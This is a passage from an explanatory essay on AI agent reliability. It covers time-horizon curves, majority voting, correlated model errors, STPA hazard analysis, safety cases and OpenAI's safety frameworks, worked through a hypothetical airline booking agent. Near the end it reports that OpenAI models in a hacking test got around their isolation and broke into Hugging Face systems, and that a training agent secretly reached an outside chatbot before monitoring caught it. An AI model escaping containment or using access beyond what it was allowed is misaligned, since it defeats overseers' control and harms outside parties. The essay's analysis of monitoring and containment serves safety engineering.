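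The table applies the three curves to GPT-5, whose horizons were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The last column is for a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and curves of the same shape, working on the airline's three-minute requests.

| Curve | GPT-5's 99% horizon | Failures in 30,000 three-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, through the 50% point | 2 minutes | 26 |
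| METR's logistic curve, through both points | 29 seconds | 130 |
| Weibull curve, through both points | 14 seconds | 240 |

The Weibull and logistic curves differ only twofold at 99% here because they have to pass through the same two points. Ord's twentyfold gap comes from separate fits, so its size depends partly on how an analyst fits the curves. Even so, the predicted number of failures varies by a factor of nine, and the airline couldn't tell from GPT-5's 50% horizon alone which prediction to trust.

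### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

More tests of the usual kind would not easily distinguish the two curves. Hamilton estimates that doing so at very low failure rates would take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally unrelated to one another. METR's current set has 228 tasks, spread over lengths from about a second to 30 hours.

In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. The rule of three gives the same number for a failure rate of 1%. The share of faulty tasks would have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible or wrongly scored, every model would score below 99%, and METR would have to report a horizon of zero for all of them. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them.

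Models also occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, which makes the fitted curve too shallow, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, although its record had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled.

METR also tried a curve in which the success rate never rises above 99.5%, on the assumption that an agent will sometimes fail however easy the task. This curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard one. If it is right, no task is short enough for an agent to succeed 99.9% of the time, so there is no 99.9% horizon. The available data therefore don't establish whether a 99.9% horizon exists or how long it would be.

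Even the 80% horizon is in dispute. Most of METR's alternative curves lengthened it for recent models, by up to 100%. Moss (*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, 2026) argues that METR's 80% horizon is about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it.

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis suggests caution in extending the curve down to booking requests. METR assumed a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. They replaced it with a flexible curve, which predicted unseen results better. On that curve, difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. An agent's success rate may therefore be little better on three-minute tasks than on half-hour ones, whereas all three curves in the table predict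 a large improvement. The reanalysis doesn't give a 99% horizon.

### Whether the hazard really falls

Hamilton interpreted the declining hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. Ord had mentioned a simpler possibility in 2025, that each task has a constant hazard, but the hazard is higher for some tasks than for others. Successes on long tasks would then come mostly from the safer kinds, so the average curve would flatten as if the hazard were falling.

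Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve with one result per task cannot distinguish these explanations. Repeated runs of each task can, under certain assumptions, because they show how much tasks differ. In Zhao's main analyses of METR's repeated runs, no model's hazard clearly fell. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the hazard rises over at least part of a task. This finding is fragile, since it disappeared for all ten leading models in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. It also depends on the assumption that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and METR has never tested the same task at several lengths.

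If an agent becomes more likely to fail as it works, the airline should split long requests into shorter ones or restart the agent between stages. If instead some kinds of request are harder than others, the airline should identify them and pass them to staff.

For three-minute requests, the airline can count failures directly instead of choosing a curve. The three curves in the table predict about 3, 13 and 24 failures in 3,000 varied test requests, which are far enough apart that a count would be more useful than any of the curves. The runs would cost about $300, plus the work of checking the bookings. Extrapolation is harder to avoid for tasks that take a person a week, because each one costs far more to set up and score, and nobody has thousands of them.

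## Redundancy, voting and independent checks

Testing measures an agent's reliability but doesn't improve it. Engineers can make a system more reliable than its parts through redundancy, which means giving several parts the same job so that the system keeps working if one fails.

### Two votes out of three

Suppose three copies of the booking agent each propose a change to the same reservation, and ordinary software carries out whatever at least two of them agree on. Each copy is wrong with probability p. The vote can go wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

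P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.05, this is 0.00725, so three agents that each get 5% of requests wrong would together get about 0.7% wrong if they failed independently. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because when two agents make different mistakes there is no majority, and the airline can pass the request to a clerk.

Voting helps only when each copy of an agent is right more than half the time. If three copies each failed independently on 60% of requests, the majority would fail on about 65%. The software that counts the votes also has to be far more reliable than the agents, because it has no backup.

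### Failures with a common cause

A common-cause failure is one that defeats several parts at once. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* gives vibration, temperature and improper maintenance as typical causes. Engineers usually allow for such failures with the beta-factor model, which has become the standard choice because IEC 61508 considers it, according to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat. The factor β is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause common to all the parts. For a vote among three,

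P ≈ βp + 3[(1 − β)p]² − 2[(1 − β)p]³.

If half of the booking agent's failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.025 and the rest add about 0.002, so the vote fails on about 2.7% of requests. Voting then reduces failures by a factor of less than two, instead of seven.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Three copies vote | Five copies vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
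| 50% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

Adding copies cannot bring the failure rate below βp. The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always makes every copy fail, but it shows why β matters more than the number of copies.

Voting could still save more than it costs. Two extra copies would add $6,000 to the assumed monthly model bill of $3,000. Even with β at 50%, they would prevent about 700 of the 1,500 wrong bookings, saving almost $28,000 at the assumed $40 each.

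Severe failures are harder to reduce this way. One request in 10,000 ends in a severe failure, and three independent copies would cut this to one in 33 million. But if 10% of the original failures had a common cause, the rate would be one in 100,000, barely within the airline's limit. At 50%, it would be one in 20,000.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Redundancy works well against wear because identical pumps rarely wear out at the same moment. It doesn't protect against a bug in an ordinary program, because identical copies all give the same wrong answer. N-version programming is meant to avoid this by having separate teams write their own versions of the program and taking a vote among the outputs. Its reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

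In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

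Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounding. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

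The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's inventors, and his former students. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote their objections that the students who wrote the programs had followed no strict development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small. The critics also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which only one pair among 82 faults was identical.

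Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input and so defeat a vote. UCLA's 64-page specification had also dictated many of the algorithms, leaving programmers less room to differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently, and it was Knight and Leveson's best evidence because one of their critics had taken part in it. Cai, Lyu and Vouk later wrote in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that the matter was still debatable.

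Neither experiment showed that voting was useless. Knight and Leveson's programs, voting in groups of three, failed on an average of 0.004% of tests. Single programs failed more than 15 times as often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups' average would have been about 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers should not calculate reliability as if the programs failed independently.

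Cost was a major obstacle to N-version programming, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how language models have revived interest by making programs cheap to write. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million further tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Having the programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

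Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far for N-version programming with coding agents, but one very poor program caused more than half of the failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged 173 failures each. Another 18 programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, apparently in most cases on the same 400 or so inputs. The most common mistake was to draw the wrong kind of circle around three points. Voting removed the very poor program's errors but failed whenever two of the three programs shared this common mistake.

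### How often models make the same mistake

An airline could try to avoid shared mistakes by polling models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on a set with more answer choices, the figures were 42% and 13%.

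Models' errors can overlap enough to make a vote less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

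Models also share errors when they have no list of answers to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. On the 500 calculations in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the correlation between any two models' results was at most 0.65.

The evidence conflicts on whether stronger models share more errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found the reverse for twelve models on 224 programming problems, where the stronger models' programs failed on more distinctive sets of tests.

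The two studies measure different things, which may explain why their results conflict. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. For strong models, these are mostly hard questions, where models may choose the same wrong answer, or questions with a faulty answer key, where good models agree on the right answer but are marked wrong. In the programming study, weak models often shared simple errors that strong ones avoided, such as choosing a method too slow for large inputs. Neither study covers the best models of late 2026.

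Mixing models makes voting more effective. In the programming study, voting among five programs from a mix of models raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. But no combination beat the best single model, so an airline should test that model alone before paying for several.

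The choice of partner matters too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models in pairs, rating two models as more similar the better a compression program could exploit patterns common to their texts. The most different pairs had about half as much excess overlap in their errors as the most similar pairs. This measure of overlap partly discounts wrong answers that most models tend to give, although such answers would still make a vote fail. The airline would learn more by counting how often two candidate models fail on the same booking requests.

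Two agents are enough if the system can stop safely when they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An airline could send disagreements to its clerks. If the agents shared half of their failures, the clerks would receive about 49 requests a day, and another 25 or so would still go wrong because both agents made the same mistake.

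### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result for voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. A model that made one error in 1,000 moves would have essentially no chance of finishing without a mistake.

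Meyerson and colleagues used a separate language model call for each move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return one move and the resulting position, which went into the next call.

For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors fall on a single wrong answer, which is the worst case, the correct answer wins with probability

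1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this probability to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of completing the whole task. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the chance is about 35% for a lead of two votes and 99.9% for a lead of three. The lead needed grows very slowly with the length of the task. For a billion steps, a lead of four would be enough.

The system used a lead of three and completed every move correctly. This took at least three calls per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, after estimating each candidate's cost from its price and error rate. The more advanced proprietary models would have cost thousands of dollars more, even if some of them had made fewer errors.

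Voting could correct the model's errors on this task, even though all the votes came from that one model, because the errors were mostly random slips rather than shared mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 of the moves twice, no move went wrong both times. The booking agent's failures on infant tickets, by contrast, would recur in every vote.

The system also discarded answers that showed signs of confusion. It rejected any answer longer than 750 tokens, because the error rate rose to about one in ten beyond roughly 700 tokens, and any badly formatted answer, including those that left out a disk or listed one twice. These rules reduced the number of moves on which the first two answers were both wrong. Even so, one move needed 18 votes because the model kept making the same kind of mistake.

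Small steps were essential. If each call had to produce 10,000 moves, a rate of one error per 1,000 moves would leave one answer in 22,000 correct, and two answers would almost never match. Each move also had exactly one right answer, so software could count votes by matching identical replies. Most importantly, the right answer was the most common one. If a model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its success rate to 23%, and a larger lead reduces it further.

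Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied the strategy, leaving the model nothing to plan, to separate following instructions from working out what to do. In a smaller experiment, the system had to divide up multiplication problems by itself, and it solved all of those with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. No one seems to have published a replication of the million-step result on less regular work. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses the result to illustrate a theory but does not repeat the experiment.

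Parts of the booking agent's work resemble the puzzle. Calculating a change fee from a written fare rule has one right answer, and the airline could split the calculation into small steps. Choosing a new flight is different, because two good agents may suggest different flights that both suit the passenger, which would split the vote. If a passenger with two Friday bookings asks to cancel "the Friday one", several copies of an agent may all guess the same wrong booking, when the right response is to ask which one the passenger means.

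### Checks that fail for different reasons

The wrong answers in the 18-vote contest would have put disk 13 on top of disk 2, which breaks the rules of the puzzle. A few lines of ordinary code could have rejected that move without a vote. The code wouldn't need to know the best move, and it wouldn't misread the position as the model did.

The airline's guard has the same advantage. If its rules covered 95% of the ways the agent could cause a severe failure and always worked in those cases, severe failures would fall from one in 10,000 requests to one in 200,000. A vote among three copies with half their failures in common would reduce them only to one in 20,000.

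Different checks catch different mistakes. A type checker, which tests whether each piece of data is of the right kind, would reject a cancellation with no ticket number but accept a valid date that the passenger didn't want. A transaction limit, such as the hourly cap on cancellations, restricts the number of changes without checking whether each one is right. Even if every copy of the agent voted for the same wrong cancellations, a limit of five an hour would stop them after the fifth. At the 20 cancellations a day assumed earlier, the agent would almost never reach that limit on an ordinary day, but it would in a storm, so staff would need a way to raise it.

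A second language model that reviews the agent's proposals is closer to another vote than to a fixed rule. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer it would have given itself. The airline should therefore measure how many of the agent's actual errors a reviewer catches before relying on it.

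Fixed rules can also contain the same mistakes the agent makes. If an employee misreads the fare conditions and writes the same error into the agent's instructions and the guard's code, the guard will approve the wrong changes that result. The same could happen if one language model both runs the agent and writes the guard. The airline can reduce this risk by having someone else write the guard's rules directly from the fare conditions, then testing them on requests the agent has already got wrong.

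## Whether reliability engineering applies to systems without a full specification

Error budgets, votes and guards all depend on someone being able to define a wrong booking, which an airline can mostly do. People in AI safety disagree about whether anyone can define an error for agents whose work is more open-ended, and therefore about whether reliability engineering fits such agents at all.

### Achiam's charge and Byrnes's answer

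In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI complained on Twitter that people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity had wholesale rejected the safety practices of other engineering fields. He called this "one of the dumbest mistakes" that a group of smart people had ever made. A year later he called for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, that would describe how an AI should behave in each area of use and how much error is acceptable. Such a document would contain at least two parts of a reliability target, namely a definition of failure and a number for the acceptable level of error.

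Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*. He had spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and part of the Parker Solar Probe. In his account, engineers of such systems know exactly what the device should do in every situation that matters, what conditions it will meet, and why it works. They express this understanding in models that predict the performance of the whole from the tolerances and failure probabilities of its parts.

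Tests then serve mainly to check the models. Engineers record large amounts of data, not just a pass or a fail, because a measurement that differs from the prediction can reveal a problem nobody had thought of. If the airline counts failures and finds no severe ones in 300,000 requests completed by the booking agent, it learns that such failures are rare under the conditions it tested. Engineers who find that a sensor vibrates as a model predicted also have some reason to trust the model under conditions they cannot test.

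Byrnes argues that nobody could have this kind of knowledge about an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. His example is an AGI that founds and runs an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. A sensor's specification can set how often it must report a measurement and how much noise is acceptable. But nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run Amazon's cloud computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet. The AGI would be valuable because it could work out what to do without a specification.

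Byrnes still calls engineers' practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time in a very new situation, which is how he expects advanced AI to arrive. The specification would presumably have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions, and he admits that he does not know how to write it. He also doubts that OpenAI or its competitors have the ability, culture or time for such engineering. Achiam and Byrnes therefore agree more about the value of rigorous engineering than their exchange suggests, though they disagree about whether a long list of required behaviours would be a useful start.

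The booking agent lies between the sensor and the imaginary company founder. The airline can describe a correct booking once it knows what the passenger wants. It knows most of the conditions the agent will meet, though passengers can ask for almost anything. But it has no model that predicts the failure rate from how the agent's parts work.

### Narrow functions and unwanted outcomes

One reader of Byrnes's post replied that engineers could set numerical reliability targets for much smaller functions, such as a 99.99% success rate for a single call to a language model against certain kinds of attack. Car engineers make cars safer without solving every problem that traffic causes. If 30,000 varied attacks all failed, the rule of three would support the 99.99% figure. But the result would cover only the kinds of attack tested, and attackers could invent others.

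Another reply was that engineers can specify what must not happen even if they cannot specify good work. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, its designers can require that it never be outdoors in a thunderstorm, without describing everything it does indoors. A third reader pointed out that the law already works this way, by listing many things that people and companies may not do. Others wanted to rely on physical limits. A switch that cuts the power to a data centre is far simpler than the AI inside, so engineers could make the switch reliable without understanding the AI.

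Byrnes had anticipated the argument about prohibitions. A clever AI that obeys only the letter of a list will find loopholes however long the list is. For an AI that obeys the spirit, one line telling it not to do bad things would be as good as 300 pages. Nobody knows how to guarantee either kind of obedience.

This objection is weaker when a rule can be enforced without relying on the agent to obey it. The airline's guard rejects any attempt by the agent to cancel another passenger's ticket, and the rule as written covers nearly everything the airline cares about in that case. The objection is much stronger for a rule such as "do not mislead passengers", which ordinary software cannot check.

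Byrnes answered the argument about narrow functions by saying that conditions in use may differ from test conditions. A car might be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but 10% reliable, or not reliable at all, at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that language models can become very reliable at a specific thing in a specific situation. But he distinguishes this from robustness, the ability to keep working when the situation changes, and notes that nobody has built a language model that users cannot trick into breaking its rules.

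A drop like the car's would matter even if unfamiliar conditions were rare. If the booking agent handled 99.99% of familiar requests correctly but only 10% of unfamiliar ones, and one request in 1,000 was unfamiliar, its overall success rate would be about 99.9%, or three nines instead of four.

### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on separately written programs, developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) that treats safety as a matter of control instead of starting from the reliability of parts. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, most accidents in complex systems that depend on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, not with a broken component.

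One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999. Investigators concluded that the landing sensors had probably produced a brief false signal when the lander's legs unfolded during the descent. The software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still about 40 metres up. Such signals were normal for the sensors, and the software responded as its programmers had been told it should. In Leveson's analysis, neither part failed, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact. Similarly, an agent that followed faulty instructions perfectly would be reliable but dangerous.

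Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed at MIT. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe and what could cause that. For the booking agent's command to cancel a ticket, the analysis might begin like this.

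| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when needed | The agent books a new flight but leaves the old ticket active, so the passenger pays for both |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The agent cancels the wrong one of two bookings |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent cancels the old flight before securing a seat on the new one |
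| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent cancels the outbound flight and forgets the return |

Working out the causes of the event in the third row could reveal an accident like the lander's. Suppose the reservation system holds a new seat for ten minutes and a passenger takes twelve to confirm. The system releases the seat after ten minutes, as designed, and another customer buys it. When the passenger confirms, the agent cancels the old ticket, as instructed. Better components would not prevent this. The airline would have to make the reservation system exchange the two tickets in a single step, or make the agent check that the new seat is still held before cancelling the old ticket.

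STPA does not require a full specification of good behaviour, so it partly answers Byrnes. But it produces a list of dangerous scenarios and constraints, not a failure rate. The airline would learn that the hold can expire, but not whether this affects one passenger a year or ten a day. The analysis also depends on what the analysts include in their diagram, and it can become very large. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items to track can grow exponentially, and proposes using language models to help generate and organise them.

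Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) examines a hypothetical agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and could leak confidential code. It looks systematically for causes of such a leak, so that a company can check whether its own safety argument has missed any. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI tools for safety analysis, treating the model, the software that validates and votes on its answers, and the on-call engineer as controllers. Both papers demonstrate the method, so they are better evidence that engineers can use STPA on agents than that it makes agents safer.

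### Structured arguments for safety

An assurance case, often called a safety case, presents the evidence that a system is acceptable and explains how the evidence supports that conclusion. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The airline might claim in its case that the agent will not cancel another passenger's ticket, and support this with the proof of the guard's ownership check and evidence that the login system works.

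Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024). The right-hand column below applies these steps to the airline.

| Step | Engineers' task | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the system's surroundings | Passengers, fare rules, the reservation system |
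| 2. System requirements | State what the system should achieve | Make the change the passenger asked for |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Find how it could cause harm | The wrong ticket cancelled on a full flight |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set constraints and acceptable failure rates | At most one severe failure in 100,000 requests |
| 5. Requirements validation | Check that the requirements deal with the hazards | Do they cover a passenger with two bookings? |
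| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work | The agent, the guard and the connections between them |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Show that the finished system meets its specification and safety requirements | Prove the guard's rules, test the agent |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue that all of this is sufficient | Decide whether the agent may cancel tickets |

Bloomfield and Rushby find steps 6 and 7 difficult for any system that depends on machine learning, because nobody understands well enough how a trained model works in a particular case. General-purpose models also make the first five steps difficult, because their makers do not know where customers will use them. Byrnes makes much the same complaints. But Bloomfield and Rushby assign the first five steps to the developers of each application, and the airline can attempt all five.

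The early steps also matter more than a tester might expect. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify the system against its requirements. They trace all such failures to the validation of the requirements themselves, with the Boeing 737 MAX as an extreme example. This supports both Achiam's wish for people to write specifications and Byrnes's doubt that they would get them right.

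For the steps that remain difficult, Bloomfield and Rushby rely on guards and defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that no single failure causes an accident. A guard does not need a full description of the system it protects. For example, nuclear engineers can use a few measurements of temperature, pressure and flow to tell whether a reactor core is safe.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to stop trying to align opaque models and instead engineer systems that use AI safely. They consider this workable when a system has a specific purpose, because its developers can identify and quantify the possible harms and work out how dependable the system must be. They are less confident about general-purpose agents, which do tasks such as making travel reservations. Correct work is hard to specify and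 check for travel reservations, though an agent that only changes one airline's bookings would be easier to assess than one that plans a whole trip.

This approach keeps failure rates. Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to deliver two judgements: how safe the system is, for example with a probability of critical failure below 10⁻⁹ per hour, and how confident the assessors are in that figure. The two interact. Suppose the airline is 95% confident in an argument that severe failures affect one request in 100,000, and the rate would still be one in 10,000 if the argument were wrong. The expected rate is then

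0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.0000145,

or one in 69,000. For stricter targets, the doubt matters far more than the target. If an argument for 10⁻⁹ per hour has a 5% chance of being wrong and the true rate would then be 10⁻⁶, the expected rate is about 50 times the limit.

Other accounts of AI assurance do not specify a numerical target. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough, meaning that the systems pose no unacceptable risk. The top-level claim in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) is that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks while operating within its defined scope. Two assessors could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether a risk of one in 10,000 is unacceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby regard this as a social and political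 question that depends partly on who bears the risk and who benefits.

### The numbers in OpenAI's safety documents

In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards or defence in depth in the company and national safety frameworks they examined. OpenAI has since adopted much of this vocabulary. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing to train their most advanced models by reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

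OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes defence in depth from training to public release. The layers are alignment, meaning training the model to behave as its developers intend; isolation from other systems; safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions; and monitoring. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, because it does not yet consider alignment dependable enough on its own. As more people use a model, OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This is the opposite of what Bloomfield and Rushby advise, insofar as OpenAI is relying on the model's own good behaviour.

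These documents contain numbers, but apparently no limit on how often a safeguard may fail. The most precise figure concerns a system for stopping models in use for research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the output if the control system itself breaks down. Stopping the output on breakdown is a fail-safe design, which engineers also use for valves. The 35-second figure measures response time, not how often the halt might fail.

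OpenAI could turn this into a complete target by stating, for example, that at most one halt order in 1,000 may take longer than 35 seconds. By the rule of three, 3,000 test halts without a failure would support the claim. Even if each halt took 35 seconds and they ran one after another, the tests would take only 29 hours. The monitoring's failure rate would be harder to establish, because OpenAI would need to know which incidents the monitoring had missed.

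According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI defines a systemic risk as one in which a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. Aviation defines a catastrophe by similar severity but also specifies how rarely one may happen, which OpenAI's definition does not.

OpenAI has a reasonable excuse for leaving it out. Nobody has a record of such disasters from which to estimate a rate, and a figure without evidence could give false confidence. But this excuse does not apply to the individual safeguards, many of which OpenAI could test thousands of times.

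### What divides the parties

Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what an agent is for. Byrnes has in mind an AI that runs a company for years without supervision, while his critics mostly think of agents with a limited job. Real agents already cover much of the range between them. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's staff use unreleased models with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and that OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Open-ended work like the Navier–Stokes problem can still be specified, because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a proof even though nobody could have told the agents which steps to take. Byrnes's argument applies fully only where people can define neither the steps nor a good result.

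The evidence from 2026 on whether outside limits can hold a capable agent is mixed. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 adds that they reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had clearly specified the unwanted outcome but had not foreseen every route to it, which supports Byrnes's warning about loopholes. An STPA diagram that showed only the intended connections would have missed those routes too.

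Defence in depth worked better in September, when an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours later. It has since set jobs to stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Two incidents are too few to give a failure rate, but they suggest that a limit is more trustworthy when another layer checks for breaches. The booking agent is easier to contain than these models, as long as it can get a ticket only through the guard.

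Researchers also disagree about whether a numerical target is useful. Leveson's examples show that a system can cause an accident while every component meets its target, and aviation standards require a development process for software instead of a failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby accept both points but still want a figure for the system as a whole. The airline's experience would probably support their view, because the airline can count wrongful cancellations whatever their cause. The total would include both an expired seat hold and a misread request, even though only one of them involves a failed component.

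The hardest disagreement to settle is whether good test results will carry over to new conditions when nobody understands why the agent works. Rabanser and colleagues count robustness among their four dimensions of reliability, but they tested fairly small changes, such as reworded requests and tools that sometimes fail. Byrnes worries about much larger changes, and a good score on small ones is weak evidence of how an agent will handle those.

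An operator could gather better evidence by checking its predictions. Before each holiday season, new ticket type or new route, the airline could record the failure rate it predicts from its tests and later compare it with the actual rate. If the predictions were consistently accurate, the airline would have some reason to trust its tests without understanding the model. If they were often wrong by a factor of ten, it would need a margin at least that large in its targets, and that margin would still be based only on changes it had already seen.
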